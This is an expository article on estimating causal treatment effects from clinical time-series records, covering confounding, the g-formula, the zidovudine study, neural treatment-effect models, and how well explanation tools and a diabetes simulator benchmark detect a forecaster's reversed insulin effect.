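Clinical records have timestamps, and an effect cannot come before its cause. If the illness score in the table dates from the day after the dose, the score cannot have influenced the dose. But a hidden need for the drug could still have come before both, so time order cannot show whether the drug harms or helps.

*Granger causality*, a test from economics, relies on time order. X Granger-causes Y if the past of X improves forecasts of Y. *Causality Networks* (2014) gives an example of how this can mislead, in which a hidden series a reaches X after one time step and Y after two:

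X at time t = a at time t−1 + b at time t

Y at time t = a at time t−2 + c at time t

Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* are independent random series, each with a variance of 1. X is the sum of *a* and *b*, and Y is the sum of *c* and the previous value of *a*. The best forecast of Y without X has an error variance of 2, and adding the previous value of X reduces it to 1.5. X therefore passes the test, although changing X would not change Y. In a hospital, *a* could be an infection that first prompts a nurse to start a treatment and then lowers the patient's blood pressure an hour later. *Causality Networks* adds that hidden common causes in physical systems more often produce an apparent influence in both directions.

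Researchers have tried to make such tests stricter. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) combines the forecasting test with a test for common causes, because neither is sufficient alone. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for causal feature selection in time series* (Mastakouri, Schölkopf and Janzing, 2020) shows that two statistical tests per candidate can identify the causes of a series even when some common causes are hidden. The proof depends on restrictions on the causal diagram, so the method still requires outside knowledge.

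Time order also misleads when people act on what they expect. Many people inject insulin some minutes before they eat, so the diary records the dose before the meal but not the plan to eat that prompted the dose.

Timestamps may be wrong. A hospital's medication record typically has separate times for when a nurse gave a drug and when the nurse documented it, and the gap can be large on a busy ward, according to *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support*. In *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, a nurse describes agreeing with a doctor to give 8 units of insulin when the written order was for 6. The nurse might give the insulin before the doctor updates the order, and the recorded times would still look correct. *The Generalizability of a Medication Administration Discrepancy Detection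 System* reports an infusion whose rate changed 76 minutes before the order did, because the doctor had given the order aloud at the bedside. Errors are common even for major events. *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering* reports that staff correctly documented 83% of 1,217 operating room events, such as the first incision.

Such errors can hide an effect or reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a nurse gives insulin at 1:00, a reading at 1:45 shows that glucose has fallen, and the nurse enters the dose at 2:00. A model trained on the entry times will treat the fall as happening before the dose.

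### Three assumptions for treatments over time

To estimate effects from records, researchers add assumptions about how people chose the treatments. Bica, Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Time Series Deconfounder*, state the three standard ones for a series of treatments:

- *Consistency* means that a patient who followed a treatment plan had the outcome that the plan would have given that patient. It fails if the same entry covers different treatments, such as a pill that one patient swallowed and another left in the drawer.
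- *Positivity* means that at every step, patients with the same history had some chance of getting each of the treatments compared.
- *No unmeasured confounding* means that at every step, among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would do under any of the plans.

Researchers can check positivity in the data, but no data can confirm that there is no unmeasured confounding. That assumption concerns the outcomes patients would have had under treatments they did not get, which nobody observes.

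Positivity is harder to satisfy as treatment plans get longer. Ten yes-or-no decisions make 1,024 possible plans, and even a large hospital may have no patient who followed a particular one. Positivity fails completely when clinicians or devices follow a strict rule, because patients with the same history then always get the same treatment.

*DeepRite* (Xu, Xiao and Sun, 2020) argues that assuming no unmeasured confounding is not too strong in intensive care, because monitors take so many measurements. But monitors do not record everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

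### When treatment changes the reason for the next treatment

A treatment often changes the measurement that guides the next treatment, as insulin changes glucose. Ordinary adjustment, which compares patients with the same value of that measurement, then gives the wrong answer.

An invented example with 2,000 patients shows why. At the first visit, doctors toss a coin to decide whether each patient gets a drug. At the second visit, they measure a risk marker and give the drug to 90% of patients with a high marker and 10% of those with a low one. They then record who dies.

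| Drug at first visit | Marker at second visit | Drug at second visit | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | high | yes | 360 | 180 |
| yes | high | no | 40 | 24 |
| yes | low | yes | 60 | 6 |
| yes | low | no | 540 | 108 |
| no | high | yes | 720 | 360 |
| no | high | no | 80 | 48 |
| no | low | yes | 20 | 2 |
| no | low | no | 180 | 36 |

Of the 420 patients who got the drug twice, 186 (44%) died, compared with 84 (32%) of the 260 who never got it. The drug looks harmful because doctors gave the second dose mostly to patients in danger.

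Adjusting for the marker corrects the sign. Among patients with a high marker, 50% of those treated twice died, compared with 60% of those never treated. Among patients with a low marker, the figures are 10% and 20%. The drug now appears to reduce the risk of death by 10 percentage points.

The true reduction is much larger, because the drug also works by keeping the marker low. Only 40% of patients who got the drug at the first visit had a high marker at the second, compared with 80% of the others. Adjusting for the marker in the ordinary way, by comparing patients with the same marker level, leaves out this part of the first treatment's effect. But ignoring the marker leaves the estimated effect of the second treatment confounded.

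### The g-formula

The *g-formula*, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced, uses the marker without canceling the drug's effect on it. Write a₀ and a₁ for the treatments at the two visits, l for the marker and y for the outcome. Let Y(a₀, a₁) be the outcome a patient would have under that plan. The derivation has four steps:

1. P(Y(a₀, a₁) = y) = P(Y(a₀, a₁) = y | a₀). Patients who got a₀ are like all the others, because there is no unmeasured confounding at the first visit.
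2. This equals Σ P(l | a₀) × P(Y(a₀, a₁) = y | a₀, l), where Σ means adding up over the values of the marker. It only splits the patients into groups.
3. This equals Σ P(l | a₀) × P(Y(a₀, a₁) = y | a₀, l, a₁). Among patients with the same first treatment and marker, those who got a₁ are like the rest, because there is no unmeasured confounding at the second visit. Positivity guarantees that such patients exist.
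4. This equals Σ P(l | a₀) × P(y | a₀, l, a₁). By consistency, the outcome recorded for patients who followed the plan is their outcome under the plan.

Every term in the result describes recorded data. In the example, the risk of death is

always treat: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%

never treat: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

The drug therefore reduces the risk of death by 26 percentage points. The raw comparison uses the same death rates within each group but weights them by P(l | a₀, a₁) instead of P(l | a₀). Of the patients treated twice, 86% had a high marker, although only 40% would have one if everyone got the drug. A patient's second treatment is evidence about the marker, but the g-formula does not use it that way.

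Records usually also include measurements from before the first treatment. The g-formula then averages over those too, and it gains one marker term for each additional visit in a longer plan.

### Running a sequence model forward

A sequence model can do the same calculation by simulation. Xu and colleagues write the probability of a whole record as a product of probabilities, some for the patient's next measurements and the rest for the clinician's next treatment. A sequence model trained on records in time order learns both kinds.

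Ordinary sampling draws every entry in turn, including treatments. To simulate a plan, the user sets the first treatment, a₀, has the model draw a marker, l, sets the second treatment, a₁, and has the model draw an outcome, y. The markers then follow P(l | a₀) and the outcomes follow P(y | a₀, l, a₁), which are the terms of the g-formula. In 1,000 simulated patients under "always treat", about 400 would have a high marker, and about 200 of them would die. About 60 of the other 600 would die, for a total of about 260 deaths.

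This procedure, called *g-computation*, estimates the treatment effect if the three assumptions hold and the model has learned the probabilities accurately. The user can also simulate a treatment rule, such as "treat if the marker is high", by applying it to each marker value the model samples.

A forecasting model that takes both treatments as a planned input and predicts the outcome directly would learn the misleading 44% and 32%. The simulation must draw whole values for the marker, because feeding its average back into the model would describe a patient who is 40% high, and the training data contain no such patient. Within each visit, the model must place the marker before the treatment it prompted.

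If doctors also acted on something nobody recorded, simulating forward carries the resulting bias into every later step. A flexible model would also have little data for learning the risk of patients with rare histories. In the example, only 20 patients had a low marker and first got the drug at the second visit.

### The zidovudine study

In *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000) give a real example of an estimate that changed direction as the adjustment improved. They analyzed records of 2,178 HIV-positive men in four American cities, who had checkups about every six months. During the study, 1,296 of the men started zidovudine, a drug against HIV, and 750 of the 2,178 died.

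Doctors tended to start zidovudine when a man's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, had fallen. A low count also predicts death, and the drug affects later counts. The CD4 count therefore plays the same part as the marker in the invented example.

The results are ratios of death rates, so a number above 1 means a higher death rate on zidovudine.

| Adjustment | Death-rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
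|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 2.95–4.27 |
| Measurements at the start of the study | 2.32 | 1.92–2.81 |
| Weighting for measurements throughout the study | 0.74 | 0.57–0.96 |

Without adjustment, zidovudine appears to more than triple the death rate. It still looks harmful after adjusting for the men's health at the start, because doctors also based treatment on how their health changed afterwards. Weighting the data to account for these later measurements suggests that the drug reduced the death rate by about a quarter.

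An alternative to g-computation is to weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment that patient got, given the history. In the invented example, 90% of the patients with a high marker got the second treatment, so each of those 360 counts as 1/0.9 patients and together they stand for 400. The 60 treated patients with a low marker count ten times each and stand for 600. The weighted deaths are 200 + 60 = 260 out of 1,000, the same 26% as before. Hernán and colleagues note that the methods give exactly the same answer when there are few time points, simple categories and plenty of data. Otherwise each needs its own modeling assumptions. The models used in g-computation usually have no single number that stands for "no effect", which makes it hard to tell whether a confidence interval includes it.

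Hernán and colleagues also tried ordinary adjustment for the current measurements, which gave a ratio of 0.4 (0.3–0.5). They explain that this ratio has no causal meaning, although it seems to show an even greater benefit. Suppose that zidovudine lowers the number of red blood cells. Among men with the same low count, those who took the drug may have a low count because of it, while those who did not are more likely to have few stem cells in their bone marrow, which also worsens their chances of survival. Comparing men with equal counts then makes past treatment look protective, even if the drug has no effect on survival.

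The reversal from 3.55 to 0.74 shows how much the later measurements mattered, but it does not prove that 0.74 is correct. Hernán and colleagues say that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding is never exactly true in practice and sometimes not even approximately true. The weights also show how strongly treatment depended on the men's histories. After two years, the estimated probability of a man's own treatment history ranged from 0.939 down to 0.002. Weighting each man by the inverse of that probability would have counted some men 500 times without the correction that Hernán and colleagues applied.

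### Neural networks for treatment effects over time

Several neural networks automate these methods for records with many measurements. They differ mainly in how they adjust for the recorded history.

*Recurrent marginal structural networks* (2018) still use weighting. One set of networks estimates the probability of each treatment, and another predicts outcomes from the weighted data. The *counterfactual recurrent network* (2020) replaces the weights with a summary of the patient's history. The network is trained to produce a summary that predicts the outcome but not the next treatment, so that treated and untreated patients look alike. The *Causal Transformer* (2022) is trained for a similar balance but uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. *G-Net* (2021) uses recurrent networks to simulate future measurements under a chosen plan, so it is a neural-network version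 of g-computation.

Balancing can also remove information that the adjustment needs. The severity of a patient's illness usually predicts both treatment and outcome, so a summary that no longer predicts treatment may have lost some of the information about severity.

Most of the evidence for these models comes from simulations. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) lists tumor growth and its treatment as the test case for both the recurrent marginal structural network and the counterfactual recurrent network. Researchers also used simulated tumors to test the Causal Transformer and G-Net. They further tested the Causal Transformer on intensive-care records with partly simulated outcomes, and G-Net on a simulator of the heart and blood vessels. In a simulation, researchers can compare a prediction with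 the true effect, but they usually give the model every variable that influenced treatment. All these models assume no unmeasured confounding, and a simulation that satisfies this assumption cannot show whether it holds in a hospital.

DeepRite, Xu and colleagues' method, is a typical example, with one recurrent network for the weights and another for the outcomes. In their simulation, the true effect of treatment was 3, 2 or 1, depending on when it started. The typical error was 15.0 without adjustment and 0.44 with the weights, close to the 0.21 they got from randomized data. When they weakened positivity by removing more of the comparable patients, so that the treated and untreated groups overlapped less, the error with the weights rose to 13.1, even though the network had all the variables it needed.

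They also applied the method to 19,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The true effects in these patients were unknown, so they judged the estimates partly by how well they agreed with treatment guidelines. Lin and colleagues reviewed 13 studies published by the end of 2019 and concluded that techniques for validating causal prediction models were still at an early stage.

### The deconfounder and the objections to it

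Bica and colleagues tried to relax the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. They extended the *deconfounder*, which Wang and Blei had proposed for treatments given at a single time. Their method relies on patients often getting several treatments at once. If a cancer becomes resistant to drugs, for example, doctors may change the chemotherapy, radiotherapy and immunotherapy together. Even if nobody records the resistance, the pattern among the treatments then gives some information about it.

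The method first trains a network to find a substitute variable that explains this pattern. The treatments should be independent of one another given the substitute and the recorded measurements. A second model then predicts outcomes, adjusting for the substitute as if it were a measured confounder. To test the first step, Bica and colleagues compare the treatments their network generates with those of patients it was not trained on.

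Their method still requires that no hidden confounder affects only one of the treatments. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption, but argue that it becomes more plausible as the number of treatments grows. The method offers little help when insulin is the only treatment in the record.

A more basic objection is that the treatments can reveal a hidden cause without revealing how it affects the outcome. Suppose that hidden severity H drives the doses of two drugs, A₁ = H + e₁ and A₂ = H + e₂, where H, e₁ and e₂ are independent, follow normal distributions and have a variance of 1. These two equations for the outcome then produce identical data:

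Y = A₁ + A₂ + noise (variance 13)

Y = −A₁ − A₂ + 6H + noise (variance 1)

In one case, both drugs raise the outcome and severity has no direct effect on it. In the other, both drugs lower it. The substitute can explain the treatments perfectly in both cases, so the check on the treatments cannot show which case is true.

More drugs reduce this ambiguity. With 20 drugs of the same kind, the same change in the influence of H would shift each drug's effect by about 0.3 instead of 2. But H could then be inferred almost exactly from the doses, and patients with the same H would all have had nearly the same average dose. The records would therefore contain almost no patients with the same H whose doses differed enough to compare taking all the drugs with taking none. This is a failure of positivity.

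The version for time series has a further difficulty. The network computes its substitute from earlier treatments, earlier measurements and earlier values of the substitute, so the substitute cannot contain information that the recorded history lacks, although it may make existing information easier to use.

In *Estimating Treatment Effects from Irregular Time Series Observations with Hidden Confounders*, Cao, Enouen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that critics have challenged the deconfounder's assumption and questioned whether the method can reconstruct confounders in practice. In response, they require that slowly changing hidden causes have only a limited influence and that the recorded measurements contain adequate stand-ins for those that change quickly. In tests that included blood pressure in intensive care, their model's errors were roughly 30% lower than those of two earlier deconfounders.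 For real patients, though, researchers can compute such errors only under the treatments the patients received.

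## Can explanation tools show whether the learned direction is right?

Explanation tools examine a trained model. They are easy to apply because they need only the model and some records. The simplest remove an input, and the most detailed alter values inside the network while it runs. They can show how a model's predictions change with the insulin recorded in its input, but not how insulin affects people.

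### Does the model use the treatment at all?

*Input ablation* means training a second model without a certain input and comparing its errors with those of the original. Shakeri (2025), in *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon*, applies the idea to published glucose forecasters and measures

gain = error of a model that sees only past glucose − error of a matched model that also sees insulin, meals and activity

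Shakeri uses the term *driver-blindness* for models that gain almost no accuracy from "drivers", the inputs that move glucose. The paper is a review with no new experiments. The abstract describes the gain as typically near zero, but the figures in the text are somewhat higher, with errors 5–10% lower for forecasts 30 minutes ahead and 10–20% lower at 60 minutes. In the most striking example, glucose and the time of day accounted for over 90% of the importance that a transformer assigned to its inputs, and removing meals, insulin and exercise slightly reduced its error, by about 0.3 mg/dL.

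Shakeri cites a study of 47 people in which a model with all the inputs had an average error of 48.65 mg/dL, compared with 52 mg/dL for always predicting each person's mean glucose. This comparison does not isolate what insulin and meals add, because the baseline also ignores recent glucose.

Small gains are unsurprising because glucose changes slowly between five-minute readings, so recent readings already predict the next half hour well. According to Shakeri, meal times in diaries are often off by 15 to 30 minutes and carbohydrate estimates by 20–40%, and people differ widely in how strongly they respond to insulin.

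Ignoring an input is a different fault from reversing its effect. If a model ignores insulin, an extra dose doesn't change its glucose forecast, so the model can't help choose a dose. If it predicts that insulin raises glucose, a program that relied on it would withhold insulin when glucose was high and might recommend it when glucose was low.

Ablation does not reliably distinguish these faults. In the earlier example of a drug given for a hidden need, the reversed forecaster had a lower error than the one that ignored the dose, so removing the dose would clearly raise the error even though the model had learned the wrong sign for it. When habit and need contributed equally to the dose, the drug still worked, but removing the dose would not raise the error.

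The gain also comes from comparing two models, so it doesn't show how a single network uses insulin. If a person always takes insulin in proportion to carbohydrate, a model without the insulin input forecasts just as well, but a model with both inputs may still respond strongly to insulin, in either direction. To measure that response, a researcher has to change the dose in the model's input and see how the forecast changes.

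### Which way does the forecast move?

*Shapley values* divide a forecast among its inputs, using a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The method starts from the average forecast, reveals the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each input changes the forecast. SHAP is a popular version for machine learning. For a straight-line model with unrelated inputs, the value for insulin is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the dose and the average dose. If large doses get positive values, insulin raises the model's forecasts.

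In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) give the best example of SHAP revealing a reversed sign. They trained two recurrent networks on six weeks of records from one woman with type 1 diabetes and tested them on her last ten days. One network received the recorded insulin doses and meals directly. The other had an extra step that turned each dose into a curve of insulin still active in the body, and each meal into a curve of carbohydrate not yet absorbed.

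They then built a program that used each network to recommend correction doses. Two hours after a meal, if glucose was above 180 mg/dL, it tried a range of doses and chose the one with the smallest value of

(forecast − 120)² + 10 × dose²

They fitted a physiological model to five eight-hour periods after meals, then simulated each period again with the recommended doses to estimate what the advice would have done.

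| | Plain network | Network with absorption curves |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error at 30 minutes (mg/dL) | 21.43 | 21.67 |
| Root-mean-square error at 60 minutes (mg/dL) | 33.16 | 33.45 |
| Effect of insulin on the forecast, according to SHAP | raises it | mostly lowers it |
| Median correction doses per period | 0 | 1 |
| Median time in the target range, using 30-minute forecasts | 60.9% | 80.7% |

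The plain network was slightly more accurate, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked it. But it never recommended a dose, so time in range stayed at the 60.9% the woman had achieved on her own. If insulin raises a glucose forecast that is already too high, both terms in the formula grow with the dose, so the best dose is always zero. A network that ignored insulin would also have recommended no insulin, so the SHAP plot was needed to identify the fault as a reversal.

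Such a program can be unsafe even if its network has learned the correct sign. Suppose that the forecast without a dose is 200 mg/dL and that each unit really lowers glucose by 30. With a network that has learned the true effect, the program would recommend about 2.6 units. If the network has learned the right sign but only a tenth of the effect, the program would recommend about 12.6 units, because it would calculate that a large dose is needed to bring glucose near the target.

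Prendin and colleagues studied one patient, whom they chose because she had kept unusually complete records. They warn that SHAP explains how inputs relate to a prediction and should not be used to infer causes. They recognized the plain network's mistake only because they already knew that insulin lowers glucose.

When inputs are correlated, SHAP can also give the wrong sign for a model that has it right. Measure carbohydrate and insulin in standard deviations from their averages, let their correlation be 0.9, and let the model be

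forecast = 2 × carbohydrate − insulin

In its original definition, SHAP fills in a hidden input with the values it usually has, given the inputs revealed so far. Suppose a meal and a dose are both one standard deviation above average. If insulin is revealed first, the expected carbohydrate is 0.9 and the forecast moves from 0 to 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If carbohydrate is revealed first, the forecast moves to 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and revealing the dose then moves it to 1, a change of −0.1. SHAP averages insulin's two changes, 0.8 and −0.1, to get +0.35, so insulin appears to raise the forecast.

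Many programs avoid this by treating the inputs as unrelated. Insulin then gets a value of −1, which has the right sign. But the program has to run the model on large meals without insulin. The records contain few such cases, so a network's forecasts for them may be unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, advises caution with these tools in time-series models because an input's importance can depend on time lags and on correlations with other inputs.

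*Attention weights* are even less informative about direction. They determine how much each part of the input contributes at a given step of a transformer's calculation. Because they are positive shares that add up to one, insulin could have the same weight whether it raised or lowered the forecast.

### When does a partial dependence plot show a causal effect?

A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average forecast changes with one input. To draw it, a program sets the dose to the same value in every record, leaves the other inputs unchanged, averages the forecasts and repeats this for other doses.

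Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this average has the same formula as a standard adjustment for confounding:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, C = c] × P(C = c)

E stands for an average, C for the model's other inputs, and the sum runs over their possible values. If the model has learned the average outcomes accurately, the plot shows the treatment's causal effect under two conditions, which Pearl called the *back-door criterion*:

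- The other inputs include no consequence of the treatment.
- The other inputs block every confounding path, meaning every route in the causal diagram that links treatment and outcome and enters the treatment through one of its causes.

The diary example from the first section meets both conditions if meals are the only confounder. The plot from a model with both meals and insulin as inputs shows insulin's true effect, but if insulin is the only input, the plot shows the effect with its sign reversed.

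Adding inputs can break the first condition, as happens with a dataset on 506 areas of Boston. Zhao and Hastie used it to train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict house prices from an area's distance to five employment centers and other features such as its crime rate. Prices rise with distance in the raw data, but the model's partial dependence plot shows them falling, mostly very close to the city.

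Zhao and Hastie argue that the raw trend is the total effect of distance, because an area's other features are unlikely to determine where it lies. Distance may affect crime, which in turn affects prices. The plot holds crime and the other features fixed, so it leaves out any effect that distance has through them. It suggests that people pay more to live near the center if everything else about the area is the same. That reading is legitimate, but anyone who took the plot to show the total effect would get the sign wrong. Zhao and Hastie acknowledge that these causal assumptions are their own judgment.

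Clinical records have the same problem whenever a treatment changes a later measurement. In the earlier example with two visits, the drug given at the first visit worked entirely by keeping the marker low. A model given both treatments and the marker would therefore produce a flat plot for the first treatment, although that treatment on its own lowered the risk of death by 16 percentage points. A user who changes a noon insulin dose in a glucose record but keeps the 12:30 reading removes any effect the dose had in its first half hour.

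*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show *natural direct effects*, which are the effects of changing one input while all the others keep their original values. It also proposes a plot of the total effect, which lets the other inputs respond to the change. Drawing that plot requires a causal model of how they respond, which the forecaster does not supply.

### Can a test inside the network do better?

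The tools so far treat the network as a sealed box. *Causal abstraction* compares its internal steps with those of a simpler causal model that a researcher has written down. The basic operation is an *interchange intervention*, which copies an internal value from one run of the network into another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains it with a network that does addition. For glucose, it might go like this:

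1. The researcher writes down a causal model, such as: forecast = current glucose + rise from meals − 30 × active insulin.
2. The researcher picks a group of the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, that might represent active insulin.
3. The network runs on a base case with a glucose of 180 mg/dL, a meal that adds 40 and one unit of active insulin. The causal model gives 180 + 40 − 30 = 190.
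4. The network runs on a source case with three units of active insulin.
5. The researcher copies the chosen activations from the source run into the base run and lets the network finish its calculation.
6. The researcher makes the same swap in the causal model, which gives 180 + 40 − 90 = 130, and compares the two results.

If the network's forecast also falls to about 130, the pair of cases counts as a match. If it stays at 190, the chosen activations do not function as active insulin in the network. If it rises, the network may have reversed the sign of insulin's effect. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of analyzing the internals of language models, defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the proportion of examples on which the two outputs agree.

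A high score is evidence that the network implements the causal model, but the comparison doesn't test whether that model is true of patients. If a researcher wrote down a false model in which each unit of insulin raises glucose by 30, a network that had learned the reversed direction could match it on every pair and get a perfect score.

Networks are much easier to test than patients because a researcher can try any change. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* describes networks trained on images of digits in which ink color was correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with labels based on its shape in 26% of cases. An average of 13.6 edits per image was enough to certify what each network was responding to, as long as the true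 explanation was among the candidates. Choosing between causal models of a patient with the same procedure would require real interventions.

### How much does a match prove?

A network may spread its representation of active insulin over many activations, so the researcher has some freedom in how to carry out the second step. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a version that applies a reversible transformation to the activations, makes the swap and then reverses the transformation. Researchers usually learn this transformation, called an *alignment map*, by searching for one that produces matches.

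Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions this search can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it. In the earlier glucose example with a fixed ratio of insulin to carbohydrate, the true model and the fully reversed one both solve the same task. With a sufficiently flexible map, a reversed network could therefore in principle pass as an implementation of the correct physiology.

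Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentence completion. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". With a flexible map, they got perfect scores even from untrained networks with random weights. With linear maps, the score approached 100% only in the fully trained model. The proof guarantees only that a matching map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs. But the experiments measured accuracy on examples that had not been used to find the map.

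Researchers should therefore limit the map between activations and quantities or, better, fix it in advance. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends assigning each activation to only one variable, penalizing maps that assume away a causal influence, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these precautions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

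An average score can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for groups of inputs within which every swap matches. A glucose network might match the causal model on uneventful nights and fail after large correction doses, which are rare in the records but are when someone would want its advice.

### Training a glucose network to match a simulator

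Researchers can also train a network to match a causal model, rather than only checking for a match afterwards. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced *interchange intervention training*, which swaps internal values between inputs during training and penalizes the network when its output differs from the causal model's under the same swap. If the penalty reaches zero, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network.

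Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, tried this with a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Its equations describe 13 quantities, from glucose in the stomach to insulin under the skin. They built a network with one small module for each quantity and connected the modules the way the equations connect the quantities. The network had to predict glucose at a set time after breakfast from nine glucose readings taken before breakfast, nine of the simulator's internal quantities, the carbohydrate in the meal and the insulin dose.

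The network predicted that value in a single step, which would have turned two pairs of equations into loops, so Esponera and Cinà removed terms from the simulator to prevent this. They generated 200 virtual patients, 160 for training and 40 for validation, and tested the network on the simulator's 30 original patients. Matching the simulator after swaps made up three quarters of the training objective, and ordinary accuracy the rest.

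| Minutes after breakfast | Average error with interchange training (mg/dL) | Average error with ordinary training (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.04 | 12.93 |
| 45 | 16.98 | 17.55 |
| 60 | 22.01 | 23.30 |
| 120 | 19.03 | 19.39 |

These are averages over ten training runs, and the improvements are small compared with the variation between runs. The article's text reports reductions of about 16 and 23 mg/dL in root-mean-square error at the two shortest times, but those numbers match the errors themselves, and its tables imply reductions of roughly 1.4 and 0.5. With the complete simulator, including the loops, interchange training lowered this network's average error at all four times but raised a smaller version's average error at three of them.

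After a swap, the network's forecasts typically differed from the simulator's by 1 to 2.5 mg/dL. The difference was usually slightly larger for the modules representing glucose in the blood and tissues, where the equations are most complicated. Esponera and Cinà do not report these differences for the network with ordinary training, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the new method. They also do not report how either network's forecast changed when only the insulin dose changed, which would have been the most direct test of the sign of insulin's effect.

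The experiment used no real patients, and Esponera and Cinà considered the sample too small for a significance test. Glucose monitors and pumps don't provide some of the inputs, such as the amount of insulin in the liver. Esponera and Cinà also note that the method copies any mistake in the causal model into the network. The network therefore learns what the simulator's designers knew about insulin, and there would be no trustworthy simulator to copy for a treatment whose effect is unknown.

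### A wrong sign as a warning

Explanation tools are still worth using for treatments with well-known effects. If a model gives insulin the wrong sign, that is enough reason not to let it choose doses, and a researcher can find the error in an afternoon without putting any patient at risk. The pneumonia researchers noticed a problem that did not show up in their accuracy figures because they could read a rule about asthma.

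A wrong sign can also help an expert find the source of the error. In Prendin and colleagues' study, it pointed to the overlap between meals and insulin doses, and the network with absorption curves got both signs right with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhao and Hastie recommend that when a plot looks strange, researchers search the data for a hidden confounder or for an input that is a consequence of the outcome.

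Comparing several models is another easy check. Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of model to predict the fuel economy of 398 cars, and the partial dependence plots differed on whether slower acceleration went with better or worse mileage. Conflicting plots suggest that the data provide little evidence about the direction. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same confounded records can all learn the same wrong sign.

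When nobody knows what a treatment does, an unexpected sign may be a discovery or a result of confounding, and the plot looks the same in both cases. Zhao and Hastie treat such plots as a source of hypotheses to test in a randomized experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

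## How do forecasting models fare in a simulator where the true effects are known?

A simulator can run the same afternoon twice with only the insulin dose changed, which is impossible with a real person. Namazi and Shakeri used one to test whether seven forecasting models had learned the true effect of insulin.

### The true effect as a subtraction

Their simulator, UVA/Padova, is a set of equations for how food and insulin change glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it for preclinical tests. The experiment simulated 100 virtual adults for 15 days each under a version of Control-IQ, the software of a commercial insulin pump. Control-IQ adjusts the *basal* insulin, which the pump delivers continuously, and gives automatic correction *boluses*, which are single doses. The virtual person takes further boluses at meals.

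The models learned from 70 of these people, and another 10 served to choose the models' settings. For each of the remaining 20, the researchers picked four moments on the last day, which gave 80 test episodes of four hours. The test of one changed plan has three steps:

1. The simulator runs the four hours with the insulin that Control-IQ delivered.
2. It runs the same four hours with a different insulin plan. The person, the history, the coming meals and the random seed, which fixes every chance event in the program, stay the same.
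3. The forecaster receives the same history twice, once with each plan.

The change in simulated glucose is the true effect, and the change in the forecast is the predicted effect.

Eight plans multiplied the basal insulin by a factor between 0 and 4 for the whole four hours. Thirteen plans added a bolus at the start, from zero to three times the person's average bolus. Control-IQ could not make its usual corrections during these runs, so the true effect is that of the plan alone.

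### Five measures on a small menu

A made-up example with four possible doses shows how the measures work. Suppose glucose at the end of an episode would be 180 mg/dL under the original plan, and each extra unit of insulin lowers it by 30 mg/dL. One forecaster reverses this effect, another correctly predicts a drop but of only 10 mg/dL per unit, and the last ignores insulin.

| Extra insulin | True glucose | Reversed | Too weak | Ignores insulin |
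|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 1 unit | 150 | 190 | 170 | 180 |
| 2 units | 120 | 200 | 160 | 180 |
| 3 units | 90 | 210 | 150 | 180 |

*Effect error* is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and true effects. The weak forecaster's predicted effects are off by 20, 40 and 60 mg/dL, so its effect error is √((400 + 1,600 + 3,600) / 3), or about 43 mg/dL. *Sign agreement* is the share of changed plans for which the predicted and true effects have the same sign.

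Without ties, *Kendall's rank correlation* is the number of pairs of plans the model puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four doses make six pairs. The reversed forecaster gets all six wrong and scores −1, while the weak one gets all six right and scores +1.

The last two measures evaluate the choice of dose. The benchmark gives each glucose value a risk score that is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises in both directions, reaching about 7.7 at 70 and 180. The true outcomes of the four doses score 7.7, 2.9, 0.1 and 1.7, so two units is best. Each forecaster's pick is the dose with the lowest risk according to its own forecasts. The *action match rate* is the share of episodes in which that pick is the truly best dose, and *regret* is the extra risk from giving the picked dose instead of the best one.

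| | Reversed | Too weak | Ignores insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect error (mg/dL) | 86 | 43 | 65 |
| Sign agreement | 0% | 100% | undefined |
| Rank correlation | −1 | +1 | undefined |
| Dose chosen | none | 3 units | none (all tie) |
| Regret | 7.6 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

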